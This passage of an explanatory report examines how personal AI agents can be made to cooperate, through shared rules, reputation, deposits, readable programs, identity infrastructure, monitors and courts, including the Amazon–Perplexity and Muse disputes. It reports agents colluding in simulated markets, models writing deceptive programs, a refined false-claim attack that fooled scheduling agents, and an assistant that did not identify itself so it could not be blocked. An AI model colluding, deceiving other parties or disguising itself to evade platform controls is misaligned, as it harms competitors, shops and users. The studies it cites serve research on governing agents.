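One reply is for developers to adopt the same rules, so that none loses customers by making its agents considerate. The rules needn't cover everyone. In the 100-user version of Ana and Ben's dinner, each user gets 3 if every agent holds one table and 2 if every agent holds three. If a common rule limits 90 agents to holding one table, and the other ten users run altered copies of OpenClaw that hold three, the 90 users get about 2.8 each, much better than the 2 they would get with no rule. They remain better off than with no rule until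 about half the agents ignore it.

But the ten holdouts get about 3.8, and anyone who joins them gains 1. The rule is still worth having when some people ignore it, although users always have a reason to do so. Competing companies would also have to be careful about what they agreed on. They could protect restaurants by jointly banning false bookings, but a shared promise not to bargain hard would leave shoppers paying more.

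Repeated dealings can also discourage an agent from cheating by holding three tables. If Ana's and Ben's agents meet often and each permanently stops cooperating once the other cheats, cheating brings 4 once and 2 every time after that, while restraint brings 3 each time. Restraint is better when the chance of another meeting is more than one half. That is plausible for friends or colleagues, but two strangers who want the same restaurant may never compete again.

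Reputation can extend this to strangers if it attaches to the developer. A restaurant may see a particular user once a year but Muse agents every night, and if too many of them cancel at the last minute, it can stop accepting their bookings. That gives Meta a reason to restrain its agents that no single user has. Amazon blocked Muse for a different reason, but its decision shows that large businesses can respond this way. However, a courier or a pedestrian usually can't refuse to deal with a whole company's agents.

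### Whose norms, and where

Conventions in Lewis's sense are partly arbitrary, so different places settle on different ones. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France. At many unmarked junctions in France, drivers give way to traffic from the right, while Britain has no such general rule. A car's agent can look up traffic rules by location, but norms such as how long to haggle in a market or how late a guest may be for dinner are harder to look up.

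People also disagree about more serious matters. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million online decisions about unavoidable crashes from 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, but the strength of other preferences varied by region. For example, participants from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Anyone with an internet connection could take part, so the participants did not represent their countries' populations.

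An agent can reasonably default to the norms of the place where its action has its effect, as travellers usually try to do. An agent booking a table in Tokyo for someone in Stockholm would follow the restaurant's customs on cancelling. This default doesn't determine whose norms apply when two people in different countries negotiate online. It would also be a bad rule where the local norm is to treat some customers worse than others.

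Developers currently make most of these choices. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits within which other companies and users can direct its models. OpenAI is wary of taking this too far, writing in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that training models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of society's good would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But training agents to follow users' instructions is also a choice about how much other people's interests count.

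In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports surveying more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they disagreed. Still, OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make.

It is clearer who should set some norms than others. A city can decide how cautiously cars must approach its crossings, and residents who dislike the result can vote for someone else. A restaurant can decide how many reservations one person may hold. No one has comparable standing to set norms for bargaining between strangers. Clubic reports that France's competition authority has called for open standards in agent-run commerce so that a dominant company cannot set the rules alone.

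## Enforcement when no one is in charge

Goodwill alone won't sustain a norm that disadvantages the users whose agents follow it. Enforcement means detecting violations of a rule or agreement and penalizing them. Courts and platforms can do this from outside, and agents can do some of it themselves by refusing to cooperate with an agent that has cheated.

### Two neighbours and one charger

Sofia and Karim share a charger for their automated electric cars. Each night, each car's agent can move the car off the charger once it has enough charge for the next day, or keep it there until the battery is full.

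| | Karim's car leaves early | Karim's car stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Sofia's car leaves early** | Sofia 3, Karim 3 | Sofia 0, Karim 5 |
| **Sofia's car stays** | Sofia 5, Karim 0 | Sofia 1, Karim 1 |

On any single night, this is the same kind of dilemma as Ana and Ben's, so both cars stay and each user gets 1 instead of 3. But the neighbours use the charger every night, so their agents can make the same threat that could restrain Ana's and Ben's agents. Each agent threatens to have its car leave early only until the other car stays, and to have its own car stay every night after that.

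Let *δ* be how much the next night counts compared with tonight, allowing for the chance that there won't be one. If both cars keep leaving early, each user gets 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). If one car stays tonight, its user gets 5 now and 1 every night afterwards, which adds up to 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *δ* shows that leaving early is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. The threat therefore works only if the next night counts at least half as much as tonight.

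Ending cooperation for good is a harsh response to what may be an accident. If a fault keeps one of the cars plugged in on 2% of nights, cooperation will last only about 50 nights on average. The agents could instead stop cooperating for two nights and then resume, but this milder threat requires more patient users. Cheating would gain 2 tonight and lose 2 on each of the next two nights, so the threat would work only if *δ* + *δ*² is at least 1, which means a *δ* of about 0.62 or more.

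None of this helps strangers. Two drivers at a motorway charging station might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting again, so the threat of lost cooperation is worth about 0.002, against an immediate gain of 2 from not cooperating.

### Reputations and fresh names

If drivers' agents share a record of who stays too long, Sofia has to consider every driver she may meet later, not just Karim. The record needs enough detail to distinguish punishment from cheating. If Karim's car stays one night to punish Sofia's, an entry that shows only that it stayed will make him look like a cheat too. The record also needs honest reporters, since an agent could gain by falsely accusing a rival.

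A good reputation has a market value. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established seller of vintage postcards sell matched lots under his own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they saw the established name. That is a modest incentive, because a seller who took payment for one postcard and never sent it would gain about as much as the premium on a dozen honest sales.

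Reputation works badly if a cheat can come back under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Their solution is to impose dues on newcomers. For example, established agents might exploit every newcomer at its first meeting, so that its user gets 0, and cooperate with it afterwards. A cheat who takes a new name then gains 2 today but loses 3 at the next meeting, so cheating brings no net gain if that meeting counts at least two-thirds as much as today's.

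Honest newcomers lose the same 3. Friedman and Resnick proved that this waste is largely unavoidable when names are free. In a large population where people come and go and sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. An entry fee would let everyone trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who can't afford it. They also proposed free names that nobody can replace. An issuer would give each person one name per setting, and encryption would prevent even the issuer from knowing which name belonged to whom.

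Personal agents make the problem worse because they can open a new account in seconds. Unlike a person, an agent can also keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it overnight, and a good record earned with the old model is little evidence of how the new one will behave.

### Deposits that pay out automatically

Strangers who won't deal with each other again can still cooperate if they make binding commitments beforehand. Suppose the charger's operator holds a deposit of 3 from each user, and a user whose car stays too long forfeits the deposit to the other user.

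| | Karim's car leaves early | Karim's car stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Sofia's car leaves early** | Sofia 3, Karim 3 | Sofia 3, Karim 2 |
| **Sofia's car stays** | Sofia 2, Karim 3 | Sofia 1, Karim 1 |

Any deposit above 2 makes leaving early the better choice for each agent, whatever the other does, even if the two never meet again.

Software can make the payment automatically. The operator could run it, or the parties could use a blockchain program that neither of them can change. Either way, the software needs a trustworthy report of what happened. Deposits therefore suit promises about visible actions, such as unplugging a car, which a charger can record. They do little about misleading statements, such as a false claim about the most Omar would pay for the bike.

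Contracts can also backfire, as they did in Cobben and colleagues' games of chicken, where each side relied on the other to swerve. To prevent this, a contract has to name who goes first as well as who yields.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that agents can cooperate in a single encounter without a deposit, provided each can read the other's program before acting. Suppose Sofia's agent runs a program that makes her car leave early if the other agent's program is identical, and stay otherwise. If Karim's agent runs the same program, both cars leave early and each user gets 3. If Karim switches to any other program, Sofia's car will stay, and he can get at most 1. Neither user gains by changing programs, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

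The rule is fragile because a program that behaves identically but contains one extra space counts as different. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a sturdier rule. With a small probability, say 5%, the program leaves early without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs leaves early without running another simulation. That result passes back up the chain, so both cars leave early. An agent that always stays gets its user only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average against this program.

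Readable programs can also lock in unfair deals. Sofia's program could leave early on a random half of nights and stay on the rest, as long as Karim's program always leaves early. If his does anything else, hers always stays. Accepting gives Karim 1.5 on average and Sofia 4, while refusing gives Karim at most 1. Tennenholtz's result covers this kind of outcome too, so reading each other's code doesn't end the race to commit first.

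In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games like this one, where each side could read the other's code. Some programs cooperated, while others used exploitative or deceptive tactics against their opponents. So language models can use this method, but reading a program's code doesn't guarantee understanding what it will do.

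For the method to work between personal agents, Karim's agent must be able to verify that the code it read is the code that will run, and that nothing can override it. This is difficult with a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers as well as its prompt and memory, and nobody can reliably predict what it will do by reading them. A more practical arrangement would put a short, fixed program between the model and the car. The model could make any plan, but only the program could decide when the car leaves the charger. A secure chip could certify which version of the program was running, and Sofia's private schedule could stay out of the published code.

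Today's agents often skip much simpler checks. In Chugh and colleagues' scheduling tests, false claims that a commitment had been cancelled worked in every run when all the agents used GPT-5.4. They worked in fewer than half the runs when one agent used Claude, but the researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4. One agent defeated the attack by asking for proof and offering another time.

### Tracing an agent to a person

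Outside enforcement begins with finding someone who can be held responsible for an agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that agents will need shared systems built for them, much as online shopping needed secure connections. These systems would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

One proposal is to bind an agent's identity to a person or company. A car's number plate works similarly: passers-by can note the number, but only an authority can look up the owner. An agent's identifier should probably lead to both its user and its developer, because a restaurant would want to know whether Ana asked for three tables or her agent requested them without her instruction.

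The next step is to preserve evidence. Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent keep a signed record of every conversation, in a form that reveals any tampering. Programmers usually do this by adding to each entry a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that the fingerprints no longer match if someone changes or deletes an entry. If Karim's agent holds a message signed by Sofia's agent, Sofia can't later deny that her agent sent it.

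Such a record can be incomplete, because two sellers' agents that fix a price together can agree to leave that conversation out. The messages alone also won't show whether the user or the developer was responsible. To find out, an investigator would need the user's instructions, which are often the most private part of the exchange.

Sometimes it is easier to undo the harm than to punish it. Chan and colleagues suggest ways to reverse an agent's actions. This would work well for two surplus restaurant bookings if someone notices them by Thursday, but not once the tables have stood empty on Saturday.

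### Three agents and one crash

Suppose a restaurant's booking site crashes whenever it receives 60 or more requests a second, and three users' agents each send 30. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Without any one of these agents, the other two would still have sent 60 requests a second and crashed the site, so by this test none of the three caused the crash. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment rule would charge each of them nothing for the same reason, as it did with the delivery firm's two false bidders.

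Courts can get round this by treating each of several sufficient causes as a cause, and making each defendant liable for all of the damage or for a share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court went further. The plaintiff had been harmed by a drug her mother took during pregnancy and couldn't tell which company had made it, so the court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers according to their market shares. With good records, a court could divide the damage from the crash more precisely by counting requests.

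Penalising conduct is often simpler than penalising results. If the site's rules allow one request a second, each agent's own record shows whether it broke them, even if the site never crashed. But someone has to identify the harmful conduct in advance. Such a rule is much harder to write against the tacit collusion in Anthropic's market, where each selling agent only read a public price list and set its own price.

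### Making a 2% risk matter

Catching culprits deters others only if the penalty is large enough to make up for those who get away. Suppose holding extra tables gains a user 5, and restaurants detect 2% of cases. If the penalty is *F*, the average penalty for cheating is 0.02*F*, so *F* has to be at least 250 to cancel the gain. If restaurants caught half of all cases, a penalty of 10 would be enough.

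Large penalties make false accusations more harmful. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 bookings break the rule, and the system catches 20 of them but also wrongly accuses 1 in 1,000 honest bookings. It will then accuse 99 honest users, so about five out of six people facing a penalty of 250 will have done nothing wrong. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest users risk the penalty too. Cheating raises that risk by 1.9 percentage points instead of 2, so the penalty has to rise to about 263 to deter it.

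Some offenders can't pay large fines. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the BOTS Act, a 2016 law against evading ticket sellers' purchase limits. Three ticket brokers agreed to penalties of about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million, because they couldn't afford more. Most users of personal agents have far less money than ticket brokers, so a very large fine may do little to deter them.

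Penalising the developer can solve both problems. Suppose one company's software breaks the rule for 100 users. Even if restaurants have only a 2% chance of detecting each breach, they have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of detecting at least one. If the company's records then reveal the other 99, a penalty of about 5.8 per breach is enough to outweigh the combined gain. But this works only if the company's design caused the breaches. If 100 users each asked for three tables, the company has a fair defence.

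### A market with a monitor

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot rely on training and written instructions to keep groups of agents in line, because agents that behave well alone can still drift into collusion when they interact. It proposes a "governance graph", a formal map of who may do what, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review evidence. The aim is to make obeying the rules the best option for each agent.

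Their paper is theoretical, but a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), tested the idea in a simulated market. Companies in this kind of market decide how much of each product to sell, and prices fall as they sell more. Earlier work had found that language-model agents running the companies divided such a market between them, each specialising in a different product so that neither had to compete.

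The experiment compared a market without rules, one where the agents' prompts prohibited collusion, and one where software enforced a public rulebook while the market ran. Collusion was lowest in the market with enforcement. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments, by contrast, a specific ban in the prompt was the most effective safeguard. One likely reason is that a market keeps rewarding agents that find a way around the ban.

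The monitor in this experiment had advantages that a real one would lack. It could see what every company sold, the companies couldn't leave, and the researchers had given it the power to impose penalties. The result is good evidence that enforcement can restrain language-model agents where a written rule is not enough. It doesn't show who should run the monitor when the agents belong to different people and can leave.

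### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Platforms can already impose one strong penalty on agents by shutting them out. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its website. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this. Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a label that software sends to a website. A label identifying the assistant as an AI agent would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one.

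Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Comet's assistant from customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

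Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

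The decision is narrow. Smith did not rule on whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. He also left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. Muse browses from its own virtual machine, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026), and Dots have their own cloud computers, so a court could decide that Meta or OpenAI is accessing the shop, even though Perplexity was not.

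Amazon blocked Muse on September 20, ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Perplexity case. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The case is still going. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that a judge had cut parts of the new complaint but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed.

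Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that Amazon's Conditions of Use are a contract that binds the shopper and not Meta. But Amazon's complaints are mostly about Meta: Meta didn't announce that Muse would visit, Muse doesn't identify itself, and it appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

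Amazon also publishes a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors may read. In September, Amazon used it to ask 99 named agents to stay off the entire site. Muse was not among them because Meta had published no label for it. Even a listed agent could ignore the file, since it is only a request.

Agents have little reason to identify themselves to a shop that blocks every agent it recognises, because an agent that passes for a human can still do the shopping. Shops that want agents to identify themselves will have to let at least some of them in, perhaps with limits on what they may do. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has said that Muse can complete purchases on its platform. The Paypers reports that Amazon's own agent for buying from other companies' websites identifies itself and that brands can opt out.

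Amazon has a commercial interest in this dispute because it offers a rival shopping assistant and earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, much of which depends on people looking at its pages. Its security concerns may be sincere, but Smith found its evidence of harm weak. It is hard to tell whether a platform is enforcing rules on its own property or keeping out competitors.

### Courts and regulators

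Courts can already settle some disputes between users. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. If Omar's agent agrees to buy the bike for $53, he probably can't back out just because he never saw the offer.

Responsibility for harm to other people is harder to assign. The law of agency developed around human agents, who can be personally liable when they exceed their authority. Software has no money and can't be sued, so responsibility has to fall on the user, the developer or both. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, and ordered the airline to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars. But Air Canada ran the chatbot for its own business, while the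 developer and user of a personal agent can each argue that the other is responsible.

A sensible test, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents in general, is to ask who could have avoided the harm with the least trouble or expense. The man in Bengaluru who ordered a courier never asked for a call every minute, and the assistant's developer could have capped the number of calls. A user who tells an agent to hold three tables could avoid the harm by not giving that instruction. Many cases will fall between these, such as when a user tells an agent to do "whatever it takes" and the agent takes this literally.

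The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the developer was careless. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed dinner or a worse price. Most of the harms in this report are small losses like these, spread across many people who would never go to court over them.

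Regulators can act on behalf of such people, though usually only where lawmakers have addressed a specific practice. The BOTS Act isn't limited to resellers, so a fan whose agent evades a ticket limit could also be breaking it. A newer New York law bans selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's agreement, but it doesn't stop a diner's own agent from holding three tables.

### The costs of being identifiable

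Enforcement requires someone to hold information about users. Records of an agent's conversations can reveal where its user goes, whom they meet and what they can afford. A proposed class action filed on November 27 gives an idea of the disputes to come. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of pages they visited even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claims.

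Some people have good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone booking a clinic appointment or hiding from a violent former partner. Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable pseudonyms would protect them better than a public register, because a restaurant could recognise a returning cheat without learning who they were. The protection is weaker if an authority can look up the person behind a pseudonym, but without that power nobody can collect a fine. Anonymous pseudonyms work with penalties such as exclusion and lost deposits, but not with lawsuits.

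Fixed costs also favour large companies. If certifying an agent costs $1 million a year, a company with 10 million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with 1,000 users pays $1,000 per user. OpenClaw's users can change its code themselves, so a certificate for the original version would be weak evidence about their copies. A rule that admits only certified agents could leave most people choosing between Meta, OpenAI and a few others. Deposits are easier on small developers because an unknown agent can earn trust by paying one, although poorer users may struggle to afford them.

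The greatest danger is an enforcer that becomes too powerful. If every shop, restaurant and road relied on one identity system, whoever ran it could cut a person off from all of them at once, perhaps over a false accusation. The institutions that Chugh and colleagues propose would have similar power, because they could revoke an agent's access. Keeping bans local would limit the damage. A diner who abused one restaurant's bookings could still charge a car, for example. But local bans would also let a cheat move on to the next restaurant, which a shared record was meant to prevent.

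Communities have sometimes enforced rules without relying on a distant authority. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes farmers who share irrigation water and monitor one another. Where they take turns, a farmer whose turn is ending would like more water, but the next farmer is already waiting at the channel and watching the time. Penalties are often small for a first offence and rise for repeat offences. A queue at a car charger could work similarly. The next driver in line loses most when another car stays too long, so that driver's agent has good reason to report the delay, and the charger's clock can confirm it.
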